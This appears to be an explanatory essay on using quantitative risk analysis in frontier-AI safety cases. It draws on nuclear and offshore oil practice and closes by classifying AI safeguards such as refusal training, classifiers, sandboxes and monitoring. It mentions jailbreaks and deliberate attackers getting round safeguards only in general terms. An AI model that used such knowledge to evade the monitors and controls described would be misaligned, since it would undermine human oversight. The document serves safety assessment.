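# Quantitative risk analysis in safety cases for frontier AI: design-stage and operational risk

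## What a safety case claims and what a risk number means

A safety case is a document in which a developer or operator argues, step by step and with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have long relied on such arguments, and researchers, governments and some developers now propose them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Quantitative risk analysis (QRA), which nuclear engineers call probabilistic risk assessment, is a separate practice long used in the same industries. It estimates how often harmful events occur and how bad they are by modelling the sequences that lead to them. A safety case can use QRA, but it can also be entirely qualitative.

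### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries. Developers in those industries used to assure safety by following product design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that the system achieves a safety outcome, and the reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. A list of passed tests is not a safety case unless the developer also explains why those tests are enough.

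Most practitioners divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines for AI. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "this model cannot break into a company network unaided". Evidence is the material that establishes facts, such as test results, logs and expert reviews. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it explains why a failed attempt by particular testers, in the time they had, justifies believing that others would fail too. A large claim splits into smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence. All of them apply to a particular operating context, meaning who can reach the model, through what interface and behind which safeguards. If a developer argues that a model is safe behind a monitored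 interface and then publishes its weights, the argument no longer holds.

Buhl and her co-authors sketch a simple safety case for a current model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) a year. The sketch uses an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even if someone tries to use it that way. The evidence comes from capability tests and reports from outside attackers. The sketch also includes a margin for a year of improvement in prompting and tooling, and once that margin is used up, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and her co-authors offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not vouch that such a case would be sound. It leaves a gap between the objective, which is a probability, and the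 evidence, which is a set of test results that someone must still convert into a probability.

The developer normally writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer challenges it, and a board or regulator then decides whether to build, release or license the system. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the same process with a red team as the reviewer, which can send the case back with objections. It also describes smaller uses. For example, when somebody posts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), the response team can consult the case to decide whether the remaining safeguards suffice. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. They do not know, among other things, how to specify the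 top claim or how to quantify confidence in an argument.

Safety cases also have critics outside AI, who say the method produces false assurance because an adequate case is very hard both to write and to review. There is little empirical evidence either way, though practitioners mostly think safety cases work.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

"Safe enough" is a statement about risk, so a safety case needs a definition of risk. The standard one comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, two engineers who worked on nuclear power. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of scenario *s*, probability *p* and damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

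R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines risk by the same three questions in *Probabilistic risk analysis*, but not every standard does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects, while the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it only by the probability and severity of harm. The narrower definition is the useful one for a safety case.

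Kaplan and Garrick prefer to express risk as a curve that plots, for each level of damage, the probability of that much damage or more. They reject the common shorthand "probability times consequence" because it gives the same result for one death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years, which hardly anyone would treat alike. Paté-Cornell (2025) similarly argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that an average loss is of little help to a decision-maker who fears the extremes most. This limitation matters for frontier AI safety cases, which deal mainly with the extremes.

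A harder objection is that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a category for everything the analysts have not thought of, and by asking what evidence bears on its probability. Analysts always have one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in that category has happened yet. If events occur at a constant average rate of φ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). A hundred years without an event is almost impossible at a rate of one in ten a year, but has a 99% chance at one in 10,000 a year and a 99.999% chance at one in ten million. Such a record therefore rules out the first rate but barely helps distinguish the other two. The extra category shows reviewers that the list is incomplete, but for a new technology its probability will be mostly judgement.

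Their second reply is that the alternatives to building a reactor also have unforeseen scenarios. This is fair, but it is a weaker argument when the alternative is to continue with something people have decades of experience with.

### Event trees and fault trees

QRA estimates the probability of a rare accident from the probabilities of more common events that analysts may be able to measure. The National Research Council's *Uses of Risk Analysis to Achieve Balanced Safety in Building Design* (1991) starts with initiating events and their frequencies, then considers what could fail given each one. Event trees show these sequences forwards in time, branching at each point where things can go well or badly. Engineers essentially invented them for nuclear plants, according to Borrelli's *Risk Assessment* (2015).

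Suppose a plant that handles flammable gas has a leak 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. Each leak has a 0.02 probability of igniting. If one ignites, an emergency shutdown should cut off the gas, but the shutdown has a 0.05 probability of failing.

| Path through the tree | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, no ignition | 0.1 × 0.98 | 0.098 |
| Leak, ignition, shutdown works | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.95 | 0.0019 |
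| Leak, ignition, shutdown fails | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.0001 |

The last line is the bad accident, with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. The leak figure is a frequency per year and the other two are probabilities, so their product is also a frequency per year. To complete the triplets, an analyst would add the damage for each line, perhaps nothing for the first, some burns for the second and several deaths for the third.

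Multiplying the probabilities along a path is valid only if each one is conditional on everything before it. The 0.05 has to be the chance that the shutdown fails *while gas is burning*. If it came from monthly tests without a fire, and a fire can burn through the control cable, the true figure might be 0.5, which would make the accident ten times as frequent. Paté-Cornell counts the neglect of such dependencies among the chief faults of purely verbal risk assessment, but a quantitative analyst can neglect them just as easily.

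A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, and it is the usual way to get a figure like the 0.05 for the shutdown's probability of failure on demand. If the shutdown fails when the gas detector misses the leak (0.02) *or* the valve sticks (0.03), its failure probability is roughly the sum, 0.05, because both probabilities are small. With a second valve in line with the first, the valves fail to stop the gas only if the first *and* the second stick. The probability of that is the product, 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, so the shutdown's failure probability drops to about 0.02 + 0.0009, or 0.021. This holds only if the valves fail independently. If the same bad batch of grease can seize both, the plant has a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once, and the second valve may add very little protection.

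The same arithmetic applies to risks other than gas. Paté-Cornell splits a cyber-attack into penetration, navigation, extraction and use of the stolen information, and some models of AI misuse have a similar chain of steps.

### Two readings of a probability

The three inputs multiplied together in the gas example could come from very different sources. The leak rate might come from counting, say five leaks in fifty years of operation, while the ignition figure might be an estimate that three engineers agreed on.

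Statisticians have argued for two centuries over whether a probability is a long-run frequency or a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick say that both camps are right about different things, and use a separate word for each. "Frequency" is the result of repeated trials, even imaginary ones. "Probability" is a measure of how confident someone is, which they define with a lottery. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have in drawing number 632 or lower. You can have the same confidence about a horse race that will be run only once. On this view, probabilities are meant for situations where data is scarce, so a shortage of data is no reason to avoid them.

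This account of what the number means is persuasive, but it doesn't guarantee that the number is reliable. Kaplan and Garrick add that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same probability. In practice, experts with the same evidence often disagree, and Paté-Cornell warns that some are biased and some are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge.

A related distinction is between chance variation (aleatory uncertainty) and lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Paté-Cornell illustrates it with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of 1/6, and only chance makes the next throw uncertain. If the die may be loaded, the 1/6 is itself in doubt. Further throws would settle whether the die is loaded, but would not remove the chance in the next throw.

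Whether a particular leak in the gas plant ignites is a matter of chance, but the engineers may also be unsure of the ignition probability itself. Suppose they estimate it at 0.02 but admit that it could be anything from 0.005 to 0.08. The accident frequency then ranges from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 2,500 a year. The central estimate meets a limit of 1 in 5,000, but the upper end exceeds it. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition of risk includes this uncertainty by putting a probability distribution over each frequency, so that an analyst can be, for instance, 90% confident that the frequency is no higher than some value. A safety case that reports only the central estimate leaves out the range, which is what a reviewer most needs.

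### A frequency of harm and a bare score

Lee and colleagues give an invented example of statistical reasoning in an AI safety case. An organisation has a new AI system for process analysis and a risk threshold of 0.25. It estimates the system's "risk score" at 0.18 from tests and field data. Since this is below the threshold, the organisation accepts the system for deployment.

The 0.18 looks like the result of the gas calculation, but it has no unit, period or named harm. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that a risk figure takes its unit from its parts: a probability per year, combined with a measure of loss, gives something like euros per year. If 0.18 were the yearly probability of a fatal accident, it would be 1,800 times the figure for the gas plant, and nobody should accept it. If it were the share of test questions that the system got wrong, its seriousness would depend on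 the questions. Nobody can multiply the score into an event tree, and no later experience could show it to be wrong. It may still help the organisation rank its systems if they are all scored in the same way.

The example is meant to illustrate a form of reasoning, and elsewhere Lee and colleagues ask for much more, including definitions of the metrics and a justification of the threshold. Their review of 112 studies found that acceptance criteria were often underspecified. Their own case study, on AI-assisted scoring of government tenders, is more specific. Two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and a human paired with an AI 2.8%, against a tolerance of 5%. These percentages clearly measure disagreement, but a safety case would still need an argument linking disagreement to harm.

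The 2024 sketch by Buhl and colleagues gives an objective of fewer than 10⁻⁷ events a year that each cause 1,000 or more deaths. This specifies the harm, its size and the period, so people can at least dispute whether a system meets the objective. However, no feasible record of operation could confirm such a low rate directly.

Risk analysis cannot determine where to set the limit. Kaplan and Garrick hold that no risk is acceptable in isolation, only as part of the option with the best mix of cost, benefit and risk. Choosing a threshold is a decision of that kind, and a safety case has to defend that choice separately from the risk estimate.

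### Design-stage and operational risk

Design-stage risk is the risk of a system as designed, with average or assumed operation. For example, a carmaker can estimate how likely a new model is to kill its occupants, given its brakes, airbags and crumple zone, by assuming an average driver, decent tyres and the usual mix of roads. Operational risk is the risk at a given time in use, and it changes with activities, staffing and the state of the safeguards. The same car is much more dangerous on a wet road at midnight with worn tyres and a tired driver. Some safeguards, such as tyre checks, also depend on someone carrying them out, unlike a crumple zone, which works whoever is driving.

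The gas plant's risk also varies from day to day. When the shutdown system is out for repair, its probability of failure is 1 instead of 0.05, so the accident rate that day is twenty times the usual one. One such day a year adds only about five in a million to the annual figure, so anyone looking at the average alone would see no reason to postpone welding that day.

Offshore safety engineers drew this line for oil and gas platforms, and it may not fall in the same place for AI. Engineers understand how a gas valve works far better than how a language model works. But a model in use can produce more data in a week than a platform does in its lifetime. So it is an open question which part of a safety case for frontier AI can rely on numbers, and how heavily.

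## How offshore and nuclear safety treat design and operation differently

Norwegian engineers began using QRA offshore around 1980 to assess platform designs before they were built. They borrowed it from the nuclear industry, where the 1975 WASH-1400 report had applied it to reactors. Critics attacked that report strongly, but later nuclear risk assessments built on it. The Norwegian regulator issued its first requirements in 1981 under the title "Guidelines for safety evaluation of platform conceptual design". Haugen, Edwin and colleagues (2016) argue in *Activity-based risk analysis for process plant operations* that this early focus on design still limits what QRA can do on a working platform.

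Design was a sensible place to start using QRA, because at that stage engineers can move the living quarters away from the gas compressors, or thicken a blast wall, for a fraction of what the same change would cost once the platform is offshore. Haugen's *Operational Risk Analysis in Process Plants* reports that the Norwegian industry generally accepts QRA as useful for design, and that risk on its installations fell considerably over three decades. Better equipment and stricter regulation may explain much of that fall, so it is weak evidence that QRA made platforms safer.

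### British safety cases after Piper Alpha

In July 1988 a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 165 workers and two rescuers. The likely first cause was an operational mistake that let high-pressure condensate reach a temporary flange, where it leaked. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, recommended that Britain replace detailed rules with broad safety goals. It also recommended that each operator write a safety case, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would have to accept before the platform could run.

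Cullen recommended QRA in these safety cases because many people live and work on a platform, the risks are relatively high, and platforms differ less from one another than onshore plants do. In *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (1992), Pape, who worked for HSE, explained how it meant to apply the recommendation. Companies should use QRA wherever reasonably practicable, but they did not have to produce a total risk figure for every hazard. A partial calculation or a well-tried engineering standard could be enough. Companies would also set their own criteria for judging the results.

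HSE made one exception, for the temporary safe refuge, a protected place where people can gather during a fire and decide whether to fight it, wait or leave. Most of the people who died on Piper Alpha were in the accommodation block, where fumes suffocated them. HSE expected the refuge to fail less than once in 1,000 years within its stated endurance time, which had to be at least an hour, and even less often if reasonably practicable. This criterion specifies an event, a frequency and a period, so engineers can calculate whether a design meets it. The result depends largely on features decided at the design stage, such as walls, air intakes and escape routes. Maintenance still matters, because the refuge can fail if a ventilation intake does not close when it should.

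Pape acknowledged that such calculations assume average human error without modelling it, because hardware failure data already include the average human performance of the places that supplied them. Pape thought this could be quite reasonable, provided that good management kept performance from getting worse. Rare, serious breaches of the rules, however, may not show up in the data at all. For these, Pape suggested working backwards to find how often such a breach would have to occur to upset the result.

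In the gas plant, the shutdown fails with probability 0.05. If the crew also sometimes switches it off to avoid false alarms, the accident frequency doubles when it is off for about 5% of the time, or 19 days a year. Even without knowing how often crews really do this, a reviewer can ask whether 19 days is plausible and whether anyone would notice. An AI developer could ask the same about a monitoring system that staff can turn off.

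Pape also listed operational uses for QRA, including maintenance schedules and staffing patterns, so HSE did not regard it purely as a design tool. In practice, according to *An Improved Approach to Offshore QRA* (Bain and Falck, 2008), British companies used it mostly to show that they met the criteria. Analysts would start with pessimistic assumptions and refine the model until the result passed, after which they had little reason to improve it. Norwegian companies tied QRA more closely to design. Operators in both countries were normally expected to update the analysis as the platform changed, but the update often fell to a new analyst with less time and a poor grasp of the old model. Bain and Falck describe a vicious circle in which the model gets worse and the client values it less. They also warn that different consultants can get significantly different results, which is a serious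 problem when comparing a result with a fixed limit.

### What changes once the platform is running

Haugen and colleagues start from the premise that, in any risk model, analysts choose a representative set of scenarios and spell out only the factors that matter for the decision. A designer must choose the layout, equipment and safety systems, so the analysts model those in detail. The designer does not yet know who will run the platform or what jobs they will do, so the analysts assume roughly the industry average.

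Once the platform is running, the crew cannot move walls or pressure vessels, but their work changes from day to day and even from hour to hour. The risk now varies mainly with that work, which the analysts represented by an average. The QRA still gives the mean risk over a typical year, which is useful to a designer who wants the platform to be safe over its lifetime but does not help a supervisor decide whether three jobs planned for today can go ahead together.

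More than half of all gas leaks on the Norwegian shelf involved operations or maintenance staff intervening in the process plant, for example by opening a pipe to replace a valve. Yet analysts following the Norwegian standard calculated leak frequency from the quantity of equipment, without counting these jobs. The jobs affected the result only through the historical leak rates, which came from platforms where people were doing an average amount of such work.

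Suppose the gas plant averages 0.1 leaks a year, of which 0.06 happen during work on gas equipment, and the crew does 60 such jobs a year. Each job then has a leak probability of 0.001. The other 0.04 leaks are spread over the year, or about 0.0001 a day, so a leak is about ten times as likely on a day with one job as on a day without. If a busy year brings 120 jobs, the expected number of leaks rises to 0.16, but an analyst who counts only valves and flanges would still estimate 0.1.

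The analyst's average may be correct for a typical year, but it leaves out the variable that the crew can change. This is a strong argument that a design QRA is the wrong model for daily decisions. It doesn't show that a better model would prevent leaks. To show that, researchers would have to compare platforms with and without one.

### Attempts to calculate operational risk

Several groups have tried to include the missing variables in the calculation. Nuclear plants had an advantage because they already had detailed event and fault trees. A nuclear risk monitor is software that recalculates the risk from these trees as the plant's configuration changes. If a pump is out for repair, the operator marks it as unavailable and sees the new risk. The same kind of calculation gives the twentyfold rise in the gas plant's risk while its shutdown system is out for repair.

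A risk monitor needs a full risk model of the plant and an accurate record of which equipment is in service. Haugen and colleagues accept that nuclear operators can realistically use such tools, but they see two limits. The tools track the condition of the plant and its barriers (the safeguards that stop an accident or limit its harm), but not the effects of maintenance work or of several jobs done at once. They also cover only the plant states that the original analysts put into the model.

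Offshore researchers studied human and organisational causes in more depth. The Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis project (BORA, 2006) created a basic framework for linking operational conditions to barrier performance. The Operational Condition Safety method (OCS, 2010) assessed how human and organisational factors affect that performance. Risk_OMT (2012) built on both and used technical, operational and organisational factors to update the leak frequency.

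The idea is to start from an industry average and adjust it for local conditions. Suppose one job in 1,000 across the industry causes a leak. If a crew is inexperienced and short of time, analysts might judge a leak to be 1.5 times as likely as average and use 0.0015. The average can come from counting leaks and jobs, but the factor of 1.5 requires data on conditions such as competence and supervision, and a judgement about how much they matter. Researchers also developed sets of indicators for tracking such conditions, but a review that Haugen and colleagues cite found very little work on validating them.

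Haugen and colleagues attribute the limited use of these methods to their complexity and to the work of extending an existing QRA to fit them. An operator would have to do that work for each platform and then keep the results current enough for daily decisions. Haugen notes that people in the industry usually give a simpler reason, that the analyses are too technical for operations staff. Both explanations are probably true. A clearer display would make the analyses easier for staff to use, but it would not fix the gap in the model that the leak example points to.

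MIRMAP (Modelling Instantaneous Risk for Major Accident Prevention) was an attempt to fill that gap with a new model centred on activities. Haugen and colleagues apply it to a gas leak that ignites and spreads. They define four tasks for the barriers: prevent the leak, control it, prevent ignition and prevent escalation. They then list the activities that could make each task fail, either by introducing a hazard, such as lifting a heavy load over a pipe or welding where gas might collect, or by weakening a barrier directly, such as disconnecting a gas detector.

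The analysts then identify the factors that influence each activity. For work on gas equipment, these include the mechanics' competence, time pressure, the documentation and the plan for isolating the pipe. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables whose probabilities depend on one another, turns these factors into a probability that the activity causes a failure. Fault trees combine the activities with worn equipment and known design limits. An event tree then sets out the possible outcomes, from a controlled leak to an uncontrolled explosion. The analysts weight these outcomes by their potential to kill people to get a risk level for each area of the plant.

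The model can rank jobs by risk and flag dangerous combinations. In the gas plant, one job on the pipes makes a leak about ten times as likely that day. If welding nearby also raised the chance of ignition from 0.02 to 0.2, the two together would make an accident about a hundred times as likely as on a day with neither job. A planner who sees this a month ahead can move the welding to another day.

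The model needs daily data on which jobs are under way, where, how many people are involved and who they are, and which safety systems are out of order. Collecting all this by hand would take far too much work, but most plants already hold much of it in their maintenance planning and work permit systems, so Haugen and colleagues propose transferring it automatically. They also point out that uncertainty shrinks as a job approaches. A year ahead, planners don't know the crew, the weather or the state of the barriers, but on the day they know nearly all of this. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether someone will make a mistake or something will break.

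The view that numbers belong in design needs an important qualification, because an operator on the day has more information about the conditions than a designer could have had. The difficulty was getting that information into a model and knowing how much weight to give it. AI developers may find it easier to collect the information and put it into a model, since they can record much of what happens in their systems automatically. Weighting it may be no easier, because they can't tell from a log of requests alone how much a tired reviewer adds to the risk.

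Haugen and colleagues acknowledge other limits of MIRMAP. It models consequences only roughly, because detailed simulations of gas and explosions would make it too slow. If someone hangs a tarpaulin that blocks the wind, for instance, the model captures only part of the effect. They also leave out unknown hazards, arguing that engineers understand gas leaks well. That is reasonable for gas leaks, but it would be hard to defend for a new kind of AI system.

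The MIRMAP model was meant for planning work, not for guiding people in the middle of a job. Yang and Haugen separate operational decisions from instantaneous and emergency ones. Haugen and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep the model up to date during a job, or that workers would trust it over their own experience.

According to Haugen's *MIRMAP*, the project ran from 2013 to 2017 on a budget of about 10 million Norwegian kroner. In 2016, nobody had yet put its conceptual method into practice, and about a year remained to work on practical problems. *Dynamic risk analysis for operational decision support* (2017), a book chapter on the project, still describes QRA's success in day-to-day operations as limited. This judgment comes from researchers who were developing a replacement, and they do not support it with counts of decisions changed or accidents avoided. But the industry's own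 next project also did little to bring detailed calculation into daily operation.

### RISP and the move to simpler methods

That project, Risk Informed Decision Support in Development Projects (RISP), brought together seven oil companies and seven engineering and consulting firms. Offshore Norge, the Norwegian offshore industry association, published the results in *JIP* (2019). RISP was about design, where QRA was supposed to be strongest. The participants complained that a detailed QRA needs information that does not exist when designers make the main decisions, so the results often come too late. They also complained that analysts started from scratch each time, even when a platform closely resembled earlier ones.

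RISP therefore replaces the full calculation with simplified methods for what it calls proven designs. A team first reviews the hazards, asks whether anything about the platform is unusual, and judges how well people understand each hazard. It then checks whether the design falls within a "validity envelope", the conditions under which the simplified method holds. If it does, designers use loads taken from earlier experience. For example, escape routes and the muster area must withstand a fire fed by 30 kilograms of fuel a second. Designs outside the envelope need other methods, which RISP did not develop.

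This approach still relies on numbers. Under Norwegian practice, accidents with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 or more must not destroy a main safety function, such as an escape route. RISP estimates that an initial fire larger than 30 kilograms a second occurs about 0.7 times in 10,000 years in a large process module, which is just below the limit. Later projects can rely on this calculation without repeating it, as long as they belong to the class of platforms it covers. Offshore Norge (2023) warns in an updated version that users who pay too little attention to the envelope may get wrong results.

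As of 2019, the participants had not recorded where experts disagreed, though they had wanted to, and had only partly documented the basis for the models. They had also postponed talks with the unions. They proposed that, during operation, companies rely on barrier management, which means tracking whether each barrier is in place and works as required. They did not study how to support decisions in operation and recommended further work on it.

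The Norwegian standard for risk assessment, NORSOK Z-013, adopted much of this in 2024. Lorentzen-Styr, Bjørnsen and Røyksund (2025), in *Does the 2024 version of the NORSOK Z-013 standard bridge the gap*, compare the new version with the 2010 one. The new version gives less weight to risk acceptance criteria and more to the strength of the knowledge behind a probability. Analysts have to assess each assumption, and the suggested method is to estimate how likely the assumption is to be wrong, how much the result would change if it were, and how good the evidence for it is. Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues approve of these changes but find very little scientific guidance on how to judge that one design is as safe as another, a judgement the simplified methods depend on.

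The standard leaves room for both sides of the argument over operation. Sandøy (2024), in *NORSOK Z-013:2024*, describes them as the "RISP-ians", who describe the risk in words and follow up barriers and assumptions during operation, and the "probabilists", who calculate the full risk and update it regularly. The oil company Equinor now updates its analyses when needed rather than on a fixed schedule, according to Samdal in *Tilnærming til akseptkriterier i prosjekter og drift*. Staff there must have a current picture of the risk at all times, but the QRA is only one source for it.

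So even in design, the Norwegian industry now accepts less detailed calculation where it has long experience. This is a poor precedent for frontier AI, because RISP works only where engineers can draw on decades of similar platforms and past analyses, and it requires fuller analysis for anything new. A new AI model may have no well-understood predecessor of similar capability. By RISP's standard, its developer would then need to do more analysis, but would lack the failure data that offshore analysts have.

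### Testing as the link between design and upkeep

RISP also shows why design and operation can't be fully separated. A riser is the pipe that carries oil or gas up to the platform. Designers may count on emergency valves to limit the fire from a ruptured riser, but only if the operator treats the valves as safety systems and keeps testing how fast they close and how much they leak. Typically, a valve must work at least 98% of the time.

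Engineers use a simple formula for this. Many safeguards fail without anyone noticing, because they normally sit idle. Let *λ* (lambda) be the rate of such hidden failures per year and *τ* (tau) the time between tests in years. For a single safeguard, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately:

PFD ≈ λτ / 2

When λτ is small, it is approximately the chance that the safeguard fails between two tests. A failure can come at any time in the interval, so a failed safeguard stays broken for half the interval on average before the next test finds the fault. Multiplying λτ by one half therefore gives the share of time the safeguard would not work.

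With 0.1 hidden failures a year and one test a year, the result is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05. Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.004. If the gas plant's whole shutdown system behaves like a single safeguard with this failure rate, the accident frequency depends on the test interval as follows.

| Time between tests | Average probability that the shutdown fails | Frequency of the bad accident |
|---|---|---|
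| One month | about 0.004 | 1 in 120,000 years |
| One year | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Two years | 0.1 | 1 in 5,000 years |

All three plants have identical equipment. A safety case that claims 1 in 10,000 therefore commits the operator to testing once a year, even if the commitment isn't written down. To meet the 98% requirement with this equipment, the operator would have to test about every five months. With yearly testing, the probability of failure also varies around its average, from close to zero right after a successful test to nearly 0.1 just before the next one.

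The formula assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, demands come at random times, repairs take almost no time and the test finds every hidden failure. The last assumption matters most. Suppose monthly tests find 90% of failures, while the other 10% stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The first group adds 0.09 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.004, and the second adds 0.01 × 10 / 2, or 0.05. The total, about 0.054, is slightly worse than the 0.05 from a perfect test once a year.

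Testing an AI safeguard more often helps only with failures that the test can detect. A filter that blocks the same set of known jailbreaks every week may still have a weakness that the set doesn't cover. The formula also assumes that safeguards fail by chance, not because someone is trying to get around them.

### Sabotage in the US nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) saw this problem with deliberate attacks and kept them out of the risk measure. In the mid-1980s it adopted safety goals for reactors, with numerical objectives for public health. *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors* (Smith, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021) reports that the goals covered accidents but not sabotage or the theft of nuclear material. The NRC considered that it had no basis for measuring those risks and dealt with them through fixed requirements.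 These are now in Part 73 of its regulations, which covers the physical protection of plants and materials, and Part 74, which covers the control and accounting of nuclear material.

The Commission nevertheless described these risks as very low and said it meant to keep them that way. It had no measure of them, so its description was a judgement. An inspector can check that a plant meets a fixed requirement, but the check does not show how often an attack would succeed.

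Event tree calculations that work for equipment failures do not work for deliberate attacks. In the gas plant, an accidental leak would occur while the shutdown is out for repair only by coincidence, but a saboteur who knows the repair schedule can choose that day. The shutdown's average failure probability of 0.05 is then irrelevant, because its failure probability that day is 1. Past frequencies are also a poor guide, because an attacker may target a different safeguard if the operator improves one.

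The exclusion still held in September 2021, when Smith and colleagues published a report for Idaho National Laboratory on ways to extend risk analysis to security. One approach they cover, Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security, considers how difficult an attack would be and how bad its consequences would be, so analysts don't have to estimate how often people will try. Their own framework for handling uncertainty is a proposal demonstrated only on hypothetical cases, so it doesn't show that regulators can now measure the risk of sabotage.

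Much of the harm that people fear from frontier AI would also start with a deliberate act, such as using a model to help make a weapon. A developer who followed the nuclear precedent would calculate the risk of accidents and meet fixed requirements against misuse. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues goes further than the NRC did, because its limit of one in ten million a year includes intentional harm. To show that a model meets such a limit, a developer would need to estimate how many people will attempt to cause harm, and the NRC thought it could not make the equivalent estimate for reactors. The chance that an attempt succeeds against a given set of safeguards is easier to study, because testers can make the attempts themselves.

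## Which AI safeguards are design properties and which are operational controls

AI safeguards are harder to sort into design properties and operational controls than the safeguards on an oil platform, where the difference is usually obvious. A platform's blast wall lowers risk without anyone acting after construction, while a work permit helps only if people fill it in and obey it. AI developers also combine built-in features with daily work, but nearly everything they rely on is software, which somebody can often change in minutes.

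### A sorting test

Three questions do most of the sorting:

- Does the safeguard work if nobody acts after release?
- Can anyone change it or switch it off while the system is in use?
- Does its effect decay without upkeep?

A pure design property would get the answers yes, no and no, and the blast wall comes close. A safeguard that does nothing until somebody acts is an operational control, whatever the other answers are. Many AI safeguards work unattended, but staff can reconfigure them or have to keep them up to date. These are labelled "mixed" in the table. "Release" means when people start using the model, including the developer's own staff, who may get it months before the public.

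| Safeguard | How it lowers risk | Works if nobody acts? | Can someone change it or switch it off? | Decays without upkeep? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Keeps dangerous material out of training, so the model doesn't learn it | Yes | Yes, further training or a search tool can supply the material | A little, as new material becomes public | Mostly design |
| Limited capability | The model is too weak at the harmful task to be of much help | Yes | Yes, further training and new tools can raise capability | Yes, as users learn to get more out of the model | Mostly design |
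| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Yes | Yes, further training can remove it | Yes, as people find new jailbreaks | Mostly design |
| Tool permissions | Limit the files, websites and programs the model can reach | Yes, once set | Yes, an administrator can widen them | Yes, as exceptions pile up | Mixed |
| Sandboxing | Confines the model to a closed computing environment, so that damage stays inside | Yes, once set up | Usually, and staff can also set it up wrongly | Yes, as people discover flaws in it | Mixed |
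| Input and output classifiers | Screen requests and answers, then block or flag harmful ones | Yes if they block, no if they only flag | Yes | Yes, as misuse changes | Mixed |
| Customer checks | Keep likely attackers from getting access | No | Yes | Yes, as people sell or lose accounts | Operational |
| Usage monitoring | Reveals misuse or odd model behaviour in time to step in | No | Yes | Yes | Operational |
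| Account closure | Takes access away from a known abuser | No | Yes | Yes, as abusers return under new names | Operational |
| Weight security | Stops thieves from copying the model and running it without its other safeguards | Partly: encryption does, access reviews don't | Yes | Yes | Mixed, mainly operational |
| Incident response | Limits the harm once something has gone wrong | No | Yes | Yes, without practice | Operational |

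No row has the answers yes, no and no. The top three come closest, because those safeguards work without staff and don't require the developer to control who uses the model.

Whether a safeguard is a design property or an operational control sometimes depends on how the developer builds it. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, describes a 24-hour pause in access for users whom OpenAI's systems flag for seeking child abuse material. Repeat offenders can have their accounts closed. The pause may need no human decision, but it is still a process that has to run correctly every day, and it depends on another process to flag the users. Incident response is plainly operational. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, automated monitoring, employees or users can raise an incident at OpenAI, and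 response teams then look for the cause and contain the damage.

### The nuclear regulator's two lists

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned a report that makes a similar distinction, NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). The report covers AI in nuclear operations, where it might look for anomalies in inspection data or advise an operator. It treats the AI as one part of a larger system that includes people, data and machinery, and lists design elements separately from runtime elements. The design elements include training data, the training itself and the division of tasks between people and machines. The runtime elements include operators, sensors and the actuators that move physical equipment.

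The trained model, the component that connects it to other systems, and monitoring are on both lists. Monitoring is on both because engineers decide before use what a monitor should watch and when it should raise an alarm, but in use it helps only if it receives the right data and someone or something responds. A safety case therefore has to claim that the monitor, as designed, would catch the fault, which the developer can support with tests. It also has to claim that the monitor is running and staffed today, which needs operating records.

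NCC Group considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to reach the reliability of conventional software, as measured, for instance, by probability of failure on demand. Nobody can fully specify what the model should do, and testing covers too little of what it might do. The developer must therefore argue mainly that the wider system is safe, by claiming that a failure of the AI would do no harm, that other parts of the system would prevent any harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. For a frontier model with dangerous capabilities, the developer will mostly need to claim that other parts would prevent harm, since it can't show that every failure would be harmless.

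A human supervisor may be one of those other parts. NCC Group warns that supervision works only if the person, like the safety driver in a self-driving car, can tell when to step in and still has time to reach a safe state. Operators may also keep trusting a system because it used to perform well, even after its inputs have changed. Supervision can therefore get worse with no change in staffing level or equipment, so a staffing record would not show the decline.

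### Classifiers and sandboxes

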